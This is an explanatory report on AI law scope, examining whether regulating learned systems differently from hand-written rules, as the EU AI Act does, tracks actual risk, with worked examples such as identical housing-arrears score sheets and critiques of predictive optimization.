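# Does regulating learned systems differently from hand-written rules track actual risk?

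## Learned systems, hand-written rules and what it means for a law to track risk

Many laws on artificial intelligence apply to software that derives its rules from data but not to software whose rules people wrote. The question is whether that line separates more dangerous systems from less dangerous ones. *Recital 12* of the European Union's AI Act, for example, excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons". A welfare office that screens claims using conditions drafted by its lawyers may therefore have quite different legal duties to the public from one that uses a model trained on old claims, even though both give the claimant a yes or a no. This section is about scope, meaning which systems a law covers, rather than what the law requires of them.

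A learned system is software that uses a decision rule derived from data by a statistical or machine-learning procedure. A hand-written rule has conditions, weights and thresholds that people chose, and either a clerk or a computer may apply it.

### Three kinds of automation

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's (2023) textbook on fairness and machine learning, distinguishes three things an organisation may be doing when it automates a decision.

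Automation may mean coding a rule that already exists. An agency has a policy on who qualifies for a benefit, and programmers translate it into software. An employer sets minimum qualifications and has a program reject applicants who lack them. Neither rule is learned from data, but much can still go wrong. Programmers may mistranslate the policy, or fill in its vague parts themselves and so make policy without the authority to do so. The code may have bugs, or the form may have no field for an unforeseen fact that any human reviewer would have noticed. As the three authors point out, people often blame machine learning for such problems when it played no part in them.

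The organisation may instead be copying past human judgments. Teachers grade essays without a written formula, so a developer collects graded essays and fits a model that predicts the grade a teacher would give. The model is more consistent than the teachers, but it reproduces any flaws in their grading and may reach similar grades using different criteria. For example, a model that rewards sophisticated vocabulary can match human graders fairly well because good writers tend to use such words, even if it never checks whether an essay's argument is coherent.

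The remaining possibility is learning a rule that predicts an outcome, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call predictive optimization and describe as "a radical departure from the traditional approach". A college picks a measurable target, such as the grades its students go on to earn, and the data largely determine which facts about an applicant count and for how much. A traditional admissions committee would debate the criteria and their weights, whereas any debate here is about the target. The college benefits because it can measure how accurate its predictions are and has had to state what it is after. But need, leadership or an unusual life now count only if they can be built into the target. The target is also usually a proxy target, a measurable outcome that stands in for what the decision maker cares about, as when police forces use arrests to represent crimes.

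Separating learned systems from hand-written rules groups models that copy human judgments with models that predict outcomes. This grouping is rough, because a model that copies a biased grader needs a different remedy from one that predicts the wrong outcome. The two kinds also overlap. When no one can observe the true outcome, a person has to decide what counts as an example of it, so a model meant to predict the outcome copies human judgment instead.

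In predictive optimization, a machine develops the rule, but a person can then apply it with pencil and paper.

### Two identical score sheets

Take an invented case. A housing association wants to know which new tenants are likely to fall behind on rent within a year, so that it can offer them advice early. A committee of housing officers settles on three warning signs and, after some discussion, gives them 2, 2 and 1 points. A statistician down the corridor, who has not seen the committee's sheet, takes the same three factors and fits a logistic regression to the records of past tenants. Logistic regression is a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It finds a constant *c* and a weight for each factor, and the probability is

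p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + 0.98x₁ + 1.05x₂ + 0.51x₃))

where each x is 1 if the factor is present and 0 if it is absent. Nobody wants to add up 0.98 and 1.05 at a front desk, so the statistician divides the weights by 0.5 and rounds.

| Factor | Committee's points | Fitted weight | Weight divided by 0.5 | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrears at a previous address | 2 | 0.98 | 1.96 | 2 |
| Lost a job in the past six months | 2 | 1.05 | 2.10 | 2 |
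| First tenancy | 1 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 1 |

The two score sheets are identical, so any tenant gets the same total from either, between 0 and 5. If the association offers advice to everyone who scores 3 or more, both sheets flag the same people and make the same mistakes, so they have the same false positive rate (the share of people without the outcome whom a system flags). "Learned" describes where a rule came from, not necessarily its form.

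The statistician does have a table that turns points into probabilities, which the committee lacks. If the constant is −2.5, a score of 0 means a risk of about 8%, a score of 3 about 27%, and a score of 5 means 50%. Rounding barely changes the probabilities. For a tenant whose only warning sign is old arrears, the unrounded formula gives 17.9% and the sheet gives 18.2%. The committee could make a similar table by scoring past tenants and counting how many at each score fell behind.

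Both routes are ordinary practice. A risk score is a fixed formula that combines facts about a person to estimate a future outcome. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) describes two traditional ways of making one. Experts can write the score from their knowledge alone and check it against data afterwards, or developers can choose the factors by hand, fit a logistic regression and round its coefficients. Emergency medicine has scores of both kinds for patients with chest pain. Physicians at a Dutch community hospital chose the five items of the HEART score, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points, from clinical experience and their reading of the literature. Later regression analyses supported both the items and the weights (Byrne, Toarta and colleagues, 2018, *The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events*). Another team derived a rival rule, MACS, by logistic regression on 698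 patients (Ashburn, O'Neill and colleagues, 2021, *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk*).

The learned sheet also involves more human choice than the word "learned" suggests. The divisor of 0.5, for example, did not come from the data. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) describes several common ways of turning fitted weights into points, and they give different results on the housing example. Rounding the weights as they stand gives 1, 1 and 1, which are unit weights, so every factor counts equally. Scaling them first so that the largest equals 5 gives 5, 5 and 2. Another common method is to divide by the smallest weight. *Predicting the occurrence of major adverse cardiac events within 30 days*, a study of vascular surgery patients, divided by its smallest weight, 0.7262, and got 1, 3 and 1 points. Applied to the tenants, this method gives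 2, 2 and 1 again. One regression can therefore yield three different sheets, and a person decides which one the front desk will use.

A learned rule can look exactly like a written one, but the example doesn't extend to the systems that worry people most, because no committee could write out the weights of a large language model. Even with the two housing sheets, the officers can give a reason for each point, while the statistician can report how well the sheet predicted arrears among tenants whose records weren't used in the fitting, and can refit it when the tenants change. These differences may well affect how much harm a sheet does over the years, but they do so through what people do with it. A law based only on origin would cover one sheet but not the other on the day both went into use, even though the sheets were identical.

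### The components of risk

*Article 3* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Drug regulators start from the same two factors. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (2023), written for medicine makers and their inspectors, adds that some risk management tools also count detectability, the ability to detect the harm. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a non-binding method for judging how AI systems affect human rights, divides severity into how serious the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether it can be reversed. HUDERIA calls seriousness "scale" and reach "scope", but this report follows the more common usage, in which "scale" means the number of people affected.

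That makes five components of risk: probability, severity, scale, detectability and reversibility. A program can be better on one and worse on another. One that gets 1 case in 20 wrong sounds worse than one that gets 1 in 500 wrong, but if the first handles 2,000 cases a year and the second a million, the first produces 100 wrong decisions and the second 2,000. Detectability matters because a fault can harm more people the longer it goes unnoticed. If a fault stops the payments of 50 more eligible households every month, it reaches 100 households if someone notices after two months and 1,800 if no one notices for three years, even though the error rate stays the same. Reversibility matters because an office can repay missing money with interest but can't give back a home that a family lost while waiting.

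When the European Commission considers adding a use to the AI Act's high-risk list, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* has it weigh a longer set of criteria, including the intensity of the harm, the number of people affected, whether a human can override the system, whether people can realistically opt out, and how easily someone can correct or reverse the result. None of the criteria concerns whether people wrote the rule or a system learned it from data, since they apply only to systems that already meet the Act's definition of AI. Still, an official could apply nearly all of them unchanged to a hand-written rule.

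None of this turns risk into a single number. *Operationalizing 'Risk' as a Legal and Computational Concept*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, notes a tension in the Act's wording, since "risk" implies quantities while harm to fundamental rights calls for a qualitative judgment. The European Medicines Agency guideline makes a similar point about medicines, where different parties perceive different harms and rate them differently. Comparisons between learned and hand-written systems will mostly have to be limited to judgments of "more", "less" or "about the same", made one component at a time.

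### What it would mean for the line to track risk

A legal distinction between learned systems and hand-written rules tracks risk if the two differ in the probability, severity, scale, detectability or reversibility of the harm they do. A fair test compares a learned system with a hand-written one that decides the same thing about the same people. A learned spam filter is less dangerous than a hand-written rule that cuts off disability benefits, and a learned model for detecting tumours is more dangerous than a hand-written rule for sorting invoices, but both differences come from what is at stake rather than from learning.

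A legislator might accept a correlation between learned systems and harm. If organisations used learned systems for more dangerous purposes, a law that singles them out would partly separate dangerous systems from harmless ones, even if learning itself added no risk. The Council of Europe treats its risk factors this way, as conditions that are associated with a higher chance of harm but need not cause it. Such a marker can be useful, but it could become less reliable if organisations change where they use learned systems. Another objection is that a law could name the dangerous uses directly.

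If learned systems and hand-written rules do differ, the difference may be one of degree or of kind. Both may turn away eligible people, for example, but one may do it more often or to more people at once. A difference in kind means that one can fail in a way the other cannot, or allows a safeguard that the other rules out. For instance, someone can mislabel or corrupt the data used to train a model, but a hand-written rule has no training data. Hand-written rules can also fail in ways that learned systems cannot, as when a programmer mistranslates a statute into code. A new way of failing adds to risk only if it makes harm more likely, more severe, more widespread, harder to notice or harder to undo.

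If learned systems and hand-written rules differ only in degree, the two groups overlap, and some hand-written rules are more dangerous than many learned systems. That suggests duties that rise with the danger. A difference in kind can justify a duty for one group that would make no sense for the other, but it does not by itself justify exempting the other group from everything else. The AI Act gives a small example within its own scope. Under the version of Article 10 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, high-risk systems built by training a model must meet quality criteria for their training, validation and testing data, while high-risk systems built without training must meet them only for testing data but are still covered by the law.

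### Over-inclusive and under-inclusive categories

A legal category is over-inclusive if it catches harmless systems and under-inclusive if it misses harmful ones. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2021) includes avoiding both problems among his tests for a legal definition, and finds that existing definitions of AI fail the most important of these tests. Ebers (2024) makes a similar criticism of the AI Act as a whole, arguing that some of its main provisions are not truly risk-based and so regulate too much in some areas and too little in others.

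Almost every workable legal line covers some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones. A minimum driving age keeps some careful sixteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it, and it may still be a good rule. Whether a law on learned systems tracks risk therefore depends on the rates of harm among the systems it covers and those it leaves out, and examples of harmless learned systems or harmful hand-written ones don't settle the question.

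Suppose a field has 100 systems, 60 learned and 40 hand-written, and 20 of the 100 are dangerous. If 12 of the dangerous systems are learned and 8 are hand-written, then 20% of each group is dangerous, and the distinction between the groups gives no information about risk. If 18 are learned and 2 are hand-written, then 30% of learned systems are dangerous but only 5% of hand-written ones, and the distinction is quite informative. Even then, a law that covered only learned systems would burden 42 harmless ones and miss 2 dangerous hand-written ones.

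On the same figures, if dangerous systems are spread evenly, dropping the exemption for hand-written rules would burden 32 harmless systems to reach 8 dangerous ones. With the lopsided spread, it would burden 38 to reach 2. Whether reaching those 2 justifies the burden depends on what they do and how many people they affect, which a count of systems doesn't measure. A single hand-written program that decides benefits for a whole country could do more harm than the other 99 systems together.

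## The case for special rules for learned systems

The case for regulating learned systems separately starts with how their rules are made. Nobody debates a learned rule line by line, and it may rely on patterns that nobody expected. The largest models also lack a specification, a written statement of what a system must do, against which someone can check their behaviour. Supporters also worry that a law that didn't distinguish learned systems from hand-written rules would cover nearly all software. Each of these could be a good reason for regulation without justifying that distinction, so it matters which systems each one applies to.

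### Seven objections to predicting people's futures

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, 2023) makes the most detailed case. Barocas and Narayanan also co-wrote the textbook chapter on kinds of automation, and both works use the term "predictive optimization" for rules learned by predicting an outcome. The paper limits the term to systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, when someone bases a decision about that person on the prediction. Wang and colleagues collected 47 examples from 387 news articles, papers and other documents, and studied eight closely, including tools for bail, child protection, hiring and lending.

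The argument begins with an invented state, West Dakota, which abolishes its minimum driving age. Anyone may apply for a licence, but applicants must pass a risk evaluation as well as a driving test. The evaluation uses a statistical model, trained on drivers' attributes and accidents, to estimate the applicant's chance of an accident in the next year. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenagers while licensing 10% more of them.

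Accidents fall at first. But neighbourhood and wealth predict accidents, so the model treats applicants differently along racial and economic lines. Some families move to richer areas to improve their children's scores, which pushes up property prices there. The model also works less well than the state hoped, because the training data included nobody under 16 and the developers used speeding violations as a proxy for accidents, which are rare. Parents can't plan when to buy a car. Teenagers who pass decide they are safe drivers and take more risks. Those who fail are bullied by classmates and can't appeal effectively, because they can't find out why they failed. Wang and colleagues think that most real uses of predictive optimization are no better, and that people accept them only because they are familiar.

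One of the seven objections is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A model may correctly flag two students as likely to drop out, but if one is failing and the other is moving to another city, extra tutoring will help only the student who is failing. The decision can also change the outcome, as when a judge sets higher bail because of a high risk score and the higher bail itself makes reoffending more likely. Results in education are mixed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, and an observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warning system that suggested little or no effect.

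The target may also be a poor match for what the decision maker wants. An employer looking for good staff may instead predict whether a flight attendant stays for a year, or how clients rate a tutor. Social scientists often use such proxies, but mostly to study groups, whereas here a mismatch affects what happens to an individual.

Another problem is distribution shift, a difference between the people in the training data and the people the system is used on. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for pretrial decisions, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.

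Some outcomes, such as crimes committed on the spur of the moment, are hard to predict by any method, so even a useful model can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Kleinberg and colleagues suggested using predicted deaths to allocate hip and knee replacements, arguing that a patient who dies within the year gains little from the operation. By their figures, passing over the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk of death would avert 10,512 futile operations but postpone 38,533 for patients who would not have died, nearly four for each one averted.

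The unequal performance behind this objection is partly a result of arithmetic. Suppose a score marks people as high or low risk, and in every group police later arrest 60% of those marked high and 10% of those marked low. In a group of 1,000 with 400 later arrests, the score must mark 600 people as high. It is wrong about 240 of them, which is 40% of the 600 people whom police never arrest. In a group of 1,000 with 200 later arrests, it must mark 200 as high and is wrong about 80, or 10% of the 800 whom police never arrest. The false positive rate is four times as high in the first group, even though each mark means the same thing in both. Developers can equalize the false positive rates, but then some other measure becomes unequal, and Wang and colleagues argue that no technical fix can settle which kind of fairness matters.

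People also need to be able to contest decisions, which requires an explanation, access to the data about them and someone to review the case. Providing these costs money, and saving money is much of the reason for automating. Wang and colleagues found no satisfactory way to contest decisions in any of the eight cases they examined.

Finally, people adapt to a rule in ways that make it less accurate, which is known as Goodhart's law. A proposed score for allocating donor kidneys ranked patients by how long they would probably live after a transplant. The proposal failed partly because it gave people with kidney disease a reason to take less care of their kidneys, since patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of getting a transplant.

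Wang and colleagues hold that each objection is either specific to predictive optimization or takes a distinct form there. Their claim depends mostly on its second half, because most of the objections also apply to decisions made without machine learning. They write that social outcomes are hard to predict "with or without machine learning", and their example of teachers who teach to the test doesn't involve learned rules. The arithmetic about false positives is the same wherever the score came from. A committee can also pursue a badly chosen goal or recommend an intervention that doesn't work. Distribution shift is the objection most closely tied to learning, since a hand-written rule has no training data, although a committee may also apply experience from one city to another where it doesn't fit.

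When all seven objections were checked against all eight systems, there was at least partial evidence for every objection in every system. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, the evidence for all seven is partial or circumstantial. None of the eight systems is a hand-written rule, so these results can't show that hand-written rules would have done better.

The objections also leave out many learned systems. Wang and colleagues sort five examples like this:

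| System | Uses machine learning | Decides about individuals | Predicts a future outcome | Predictive optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, which predicts rearrest or missed court dates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PredPol, which picks areas for police patrols | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Automated grading of TOEFL essays | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Google Maps arrival times | Yes | No | Yes | No |
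| Indiana's welfare eligibility software | No | Yes | No | No |

A law built on these objections would therefore leave out essay graders, patrol maps and most uses of a chatbot. It would also cover some harmless systems. The paper's example is a travel agency that predicts who may want a holiday and sends them advertisements. According to the paper, the need for justification depends on how severe the consequences are, whether people can go elsewhere, whether a public body is deciding, and whether the decision offers an opportunity or imposes a burden. These factors all concern how an organisation uses a system, and they apply equally to hand-written rules.

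Wang and colleagues also concede that some learned models may be "so simple as to resemble hand-coded rules", and that their analysis applies less strongly the further a system is from their definition. The statistician's three-factor housing sheet is one of these simple models, although it fits the definition. All four authors later joined the provisional author list of *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, whose framework is "agnostic" about modelling technique and covers everything from a simple regression to a large language model. The framework still covers systems that learn from data, but it focuses on using predictions to make decisions about people, however complicated the model.

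In *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, a blog post on the paper, Kapoor and Narayanan call the whole category "likely similarly flawed." They want to shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that a tool works before anyone uses it, and they offer 27 questions for this purpose. Many of these flaws could also affect a hand-written rule, so a regulator could put much the same burden on the rule's developers.

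### Rules that nobody debated

When a committee chooses the criteria, other people can object to a particular one, and a court or a newspaper can later ask why it is there. With a learned rule, as in the college admissions example, people mostly debate the target. In West Dakota, no legislator had to propose that children from poor neighbourhoods wait longer for a licence.

Wang and colleagues use the early distribution of COVID-19 vaccines in the United States to show what deliberation adds. A model designed to save the most lives would have ranked people by their risk of dying. Officials instead used categories such as health workers, essential workers and age groups. Health workers came early partly because they were more exposed and partly to recognize their bravery, which a prediction of mortality would not include. The public could remember the categories and argue about them, and states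 could start vaccinating the early groups while still debating the later ones. A predictive ranking would have allowed no "deliberation other than the choice of the target variable".

However, deliberation does not always produce good rules. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes research by Johnson and Zhang on housing assistance, where authorities put veterans ahead of households with very high rents, even though helping those households seems closer to the programme's purpose. The authorities rarely explained why. A learned rule would have forced them to name a target, which people could at least dispute. Wang and colleagues accept much of this criticism but reply that agencies could test hand-written rules too, and that a well-designed formula can often match a machine learning model's accuracy and still be simple enough to use by hand.

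The argument from deliberation may well be right, but it needs a theory of legitimacy to explain why a lack of deliberation should make a rule illegitimate. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often rely on "underdeveloped notions" of legitimacy and pay too little attention to political philosophy. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by adopting no particular theory. They require only that a system deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that its developers promise, and they mention deliberation as a further property that legitimacy may require. They called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate" in the abstract of their 2023 draft, but wrote in the 2024 journal version that it fails "on its own terms".

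The argument applies to nearly every learned system, including the statistician's housing sheet, because nobody voted to give old arrears 2 points. But the housing association could easily fix that by reviewing the sheet line by line at a meeting before adopting it. No committee can do this with a model that has millions of weights, so the argument is much stronger against large models than small ones.

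This argument also covers some hand-written rules. A programmer who fills in a vague policy alone makes a rule that nobody debated, and so does a company that writes eligibility conditions and sells them to several agencies. Wang and colleagues warn that an agency buying a decision system may be delegating policy to the vendor without noticing. This warning applies whether the vendor's rule was learned from data or written by its staff.

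### Correlations that nobody expected

A learned rule can use any pattern in the data that helps it predict, even one that nobody understands. The textbook chapter illustrates the danger with a coach who picks runners by the colour of their sneakers. If the faster runners in one group happen to wear blue, the pattern is a coincidence and will disappear in the next group. Developers call this overfitting, and they can usually catch it by using more data and testing the rule on people whose records they kept out of training.

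Now suppose that there is only one supplier, which makes sizes below 8 in red and the rest in blue, and that runners with bigger feet are faster. Blue sneakers then predict speed in every group the coach can test, so the rule passes. It stops working when the supplier changes its colours, and a coach who never knew why it worked gets no warning.

Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of returning to hospital. The correlation was real because hospitals were more likely to send these patients to intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care could have stopped giving them that treatment.

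Even a stable correlation can be a bad reason for a decision. Many US states limit how far car insurers may take into account events such as the death of a spouse or child. Bereavement can lead to financial trouble and so to more claims, but the laws reflect a belief that people shouldn't pay more for something beyond their control. An insurer can respect that principle only if it knows why a factor predicts claims. In a model with thousands of inputs, some combination could stand in for bereavement without anyone noticing.

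How strongly this argument applies depends on how many inputs there are and who chose them. It hardly applies to the housing sheet, whose three factors are all obviously connected with rent arrears. The surgery model that Kleinberg and colleagues proposed had 3,305 inputs, and Wang and colleagues consider that many nearly impossible for a person to understand, even in a logistic regression. The same statistical method can therefore produce both easily explained rules and rules that almost nobody can explain.

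Hand-written rules can also lack evidence. A coach who believes in blue sneakers without any evidence is applying such a rule, but the runners can at least ask for a reason and see how poor it is. With a large learned model, nobody may be able to give a reason, and this seems to be the best argument for extra duties on models that find their own patterns among many inputs.

### Models without a specification

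An ordinary program often starts from a description of what it should do. For example, a tester can compare a benefits program with the statute behind it. If the program turns away someone who qualifies, an engineer can trace the refusal to a particular line of code.

A large neural network is trained rather than written by hand. Its developers choose a structure, training data and a measure of success. A training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, which may number in the billions, until its outputs score well on that measure. No one writes down what any one parameter is for. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to his co-founder Chris Olah.

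The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the member states' agreed position for negotiating the AI Act with the European Parliament, similarly says that developers typically use machine learning where other approaches fail. Those approaches may fail because "there is no suitable formalisation of the problem" or because the problem can't be solved in practice without learning.

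If nobody can state in rules what makes a message threatening, nobody can specify the correct output for every possible message. Testers have to rely on examples, and a model that does well on them may still fail on other kinds of messages. General-purpose models are harder to test because they can do many tasks that their developers did not list in advance, so nobody can identify every situation to test.

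This argument identifies a feature of certain learned systems, but it doesn't apply to many others. Some problems are too hard for a hand-written program even though success is precisely defined. The rules of chess, for instance, define a win exactly but don't specify how to play well. The Council's text also counts logistic regression as machine learning, so it covers the statistician's housing sheet. That sheet has three yes-or-no factors, so an auditor could check all eight possible kinds of tenant in a morning.

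Many hand-written programs also lack a complete specification, but people can at least read the code to see what it does. This gets harder as a program grows. The argument best supports a law that covers large neural networks by name, and it gives little reason to treat a small regression more strictly than a points table.

### Keeping ordinary software out

The remaining argument is that a wider law would burden many harmless programs, because ordinary software is very common and most of it is harmless. In the earlier example of 100 systems, 40 were hand-written and 8 of those were dangerous. If there were 4,000 hand-written programs instead, and still only 8 dangerous ones, dropping the exemption for hand-written programs would burden 3,992 harmless programs in order to cover those 8.

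Critics raised this worry soon after the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In *More Than Meets The AI*, a report for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) argued that the proposed definition was so sweeping that the Act would regulate "a broad array of software", and that a narrower definition would make the law better targeted and cheaper. *How VADER is your AI?* (2024) criticizes recent proposals in several parts of the world on similar grounds, some of which would affect work in mathematics, statistics and engineering.

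If a definition of AI covers any program that turns inputs into recommendations, it includes a spreadsheet that ranks job applicants by a weighted total. *EU's Compromise AI Legislation Remains Fundamentally Flawed* (2022), a Truth on the Market blog post critical of the Act, made a broader argument about spreadsheets. It suggested that the AI lawmakers had in mind might not exist, and that their laws could therefore "only regulate the equivalent of Excel spreadsheets at scale". That was mainly an objection to having an AI law at all, and it hardly describes today's models, but the problem with a broad definition doesn't depend on it.

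The member states shared the concern about breadth. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a November progress report, describes a new requirement that an AI system work out how to reach human-defined objectives "by learning, reasoning or modelling". The requirement was meant to exclude "more traditional software systems" that people don't normally regard as AI. Several governments still found the next version "too broad and ambiguous", according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers*. The text of November 2022 limited the definition to machine learning and to logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and excluded systems that run on rules written entirely by people. The business lobby BusinessEurope (2022) praised the Council's decisions on the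 definition but remained worried about the law as a whole.

The Council's stated reasons were legal clarity and a better fit with what people mean by AI. It did not say that conventional software does less harm. It dealt with harm in the same text's rules on which AI systems count as high-risk, where it added a test meant to exclude systems unlikely to cause serious violations of fundamental rights. The test depends partly on whether a system's output is "purely accessory" to the decision.

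That separate test weakens the argument from overreach. If a law's heaviest duties apply only to listed uses, a spreadsheet that plans the office holidays would escape them however broadly the law defined AI. A spreadsheet that decides who gets a job interview might not, but it is much harder to call that overreach. A broad definition would still be a burden, because every organisation would have to check its ordinary software against the list, and any duties outside the high-risk category would apply to far more programs.

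The Council's definition also didn't exactly follow the line between learned and hand-written rules. Its logic- and knowledge-based category included expert systems, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that, according to the text, human experts usually write.

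## The case for regulating by use and effect, whatever the technique

A technique-neutral law sets its scope by what people use a system for, or by how it affects them, rather than by how developers built it. Some supporters argue that a wrong refusal does just as much harm whether a model or a list of conditions produced it. Others think that extra duties on learned systems protect hand-written rules that are often worse. Still others accept that a law must distinguish between systems somehow, but would base the distinction on a property other than learning.

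These views can lead to opposite policies. A critic of crude hand-written rules may want lighter duties on learned systems, while digital rights groups mostly want to extend the existing duties to hand-written rules.

### What the affected person can see

In November 2021, EU member states were preparing to narrow the AI Act's definition of AI. In a joint statement, *EU policy makers* (2021), the digital rights groups Access Now and AlgorithmWatch urged them not to. They wrote that what counts is "the impact automated systems have on people". If a welfare authority's software doesn't meet the definition, the duties for high-risk systems don't apply to it, even though benefit decisions are on the high-risk list.

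*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) gives the example of two systems that decide asylum cases. It reads the final Act as covering the one that infers how to decide but not the one that applies rules written by people, however complex. The applicant has as much to lose in either case. The paper also cites a scholar who would read the Act more broadly, because complex written rules can be just as hard to understand.

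*What's in a Name?* (Renda and Engler, 2023), a short paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS, makes the fullest case for a broad definition. Renda and Engler argue that rule-based systems create "comparably meaningful risks", partly because a neural network is no more opaque than a linear regression to a person who gets no explanation of either. Simple programs can also discriminate, and even the most basic can produce a wrong decision from a wrong figure in someone's record.

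They compare two learned systems, but the point applies equally to a hand-written rule for as long as an office keeps it secret. If a law forced the housing association from the earlier example to publish its score sheet, a tenant could check the total in a minute, whoever devised the points. If the same law forced a developer to publish a large neural network, the tenant would get billions of numbers and still not know how it reached its decision. Equal opacity is therefore a good reason to give everyone a right to an explanation, but it doesn't show that the same duties would be enough for every system. Renda and Engler partly accept this, writing that more complex algorithms might cause these problems more often or make them harder to fix.

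### Avoidance and mixed systems

A narrow definition also gives developers a reason to avoid the techniques it covers. Renda and Engler expect some to choose simpler methods even where machine learning would be more accurate, and Access Now and AlgorithmWatch predicted the same. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, warned in a guest essay for *Wired* that limiting the definition to complex machine learning could leave systems without oversight, according to *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition*, a short report from her university, the Hertie School. She didn't want the definition to be too broad either, and feared that a bad one might push companies and governments towards second- or third-best systems.

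Developers might also keep the learned rule and disguise it as a hand-written one. Suppose an employer trains a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and the finished tree uses only two: whether an applicant has a driving licence and whether they have more than two years' experience. A programmer can retype it as a couple of if-then statements. As with the two housing sheets, nobody reading the statements could tell whether the two years came from data or from a manager. Renda and Engler think such translation is easier than people assume.

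A law based on origin would still cover the retyped version, but a regulator would need the developer's records to prove where it came from. Retyping also disguises small models much better than large ones, because a large neural network written out in full is an enormous amount of arithmetic that no one would mistake for rules written by a committee. How often organisations would do either of these things is an empirical question.

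Many products also combine learned and written parts. In a benefits office, for example, a model might give each claim a fraud score from 0 to 100, and a hand-written rule might suspend payment on any claim above 70. If 3% of claims score above 70 and 8% score above 60, lowering the threshold to 60 more than doubles the suspensions without any change to the model. Renda and Engler warn that under a narrow definition, a provider would have to assess only the part that the law covers. In this case, the provider would not have to assess the threshold, even though lowering it caused the extra suspensions.

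Lawmakers could instead cover the whole of any system with a learned part. But then adding a learned spelling corrector to a hand-written benefits program might bring the program under the law, while the same program without the corrector stayed outside it.

### The organisation around the program

Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people. In his view, harm depends on the organisation that sets the goals, turns them into policy and decides individual cases. He calls such an organisation an "algorithmic bureaucracy" when software does part of this work. The software may contain learned models, written rules or both.

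One reason is that no policy anticipates every case. A case worker who meets an unusual case can rethink what the policy means. Narayanan takes this point from research on trained models, which apply the boundary they have learned, but a hand-written program can't revise its conditions either. People fail in the same way if their employer gives them no discretion. His example is a Facebook moderator who couldn't get a plainly racist post removed, apparently because the racism lay in the combination of a picture and its caption, and no rule covered combinations.

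He also blames many harms on the lack of safeguards such as explanations and appeals, which developers resist because of their cost. This argument supports a duty to offer appeals whatever the technique, because a claimant is better off being able to take a refusal to someone who can overturn it, whether a learned system or hand-written rules produced it.

It also creates a difficulty for laws that regulate by use. Two offices may run the same program for the same purpose but do very different amounts of harm, because only one checks flagged cases before stopping payments. A list of dangerous uses treats them alike. Narayanan also doesn't think techniques are interchangeable. A learned rule requires officials to state their goals in advance, and he doubts they can do this well.

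### What a learned rule would replace

Johnson and Zhang (2022), in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?*, argue that social policy agencies already decide whom to help mostly by rules, so it is usually wrong to compare algorithms in this field with human judgment, as research on automated decisions often does. Officials choose which attributes matter, turn measures such as income into categories, and decide which categories get priority. Johnson and Zhang call this categorical prioritization and studied it in US housing voucher waiting lists and school funding formulas.

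Hand-written rules are often crude. Suppose a household gets priority if it earns under $1,000 a month and has a child. A family on $990 with a secure home qualifies, while a family on $1,010 with an eviction notice doesn't, because the rule has a strict income cutoff and doesn't consider evictions. A learned rule could weigh income, rent and the notice together. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the argument, agencies also rarely state their goals precisely and never test whether the rules achieve them.

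*Manual Categories Versus Machine Learning in U.S. Social Policy*, an earlier conference paper (Johnson and Zhang 2019), describes a "transparency paradox" in which anyone can see that veterans get priority but not why. Politically influential groups may get their category onto the list, while stigmatized groups don't. A model that predicts homelessness could rank people with drug problems by their actual risk. Agencies that use categories also demand proof to keep out people who don't qualify, and the paperwork prevents some eligible people from getting help. A model that draws on existing administrative records might miss fewer of them.

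Johnson and Zhang write about social policy, so applying their argument to AI law is a further step. If a law requires assessments and documentation for a learned rule but nothing for categories, an agency with little money may keep its categories. Suppose the categories miss 30 of every 100 households in greatest need and a learned rule would miss 20. The law then leaves ten more of every 100 without help, and nobody records them as victims of an AI system. This argument holds only if the learned rule is better and the cost of compliance is what makes the agency keep its categories.

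Wang and colleagues call the analysis insightful but doubt that the faults are inevitable. They argue that agencies could test written rules and use better formulas. They explain that testing is rare because finding out what a policy caused is slow and expensive, and the answer is usually incomplete. They also suggest using predictions to help define the categories. The age groups in US vaccine policy worked this way. Age strongly predicted death from COVID-19, and people could still see roughly when their turn would come. Where prediction is poor, an agency could draw lots among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

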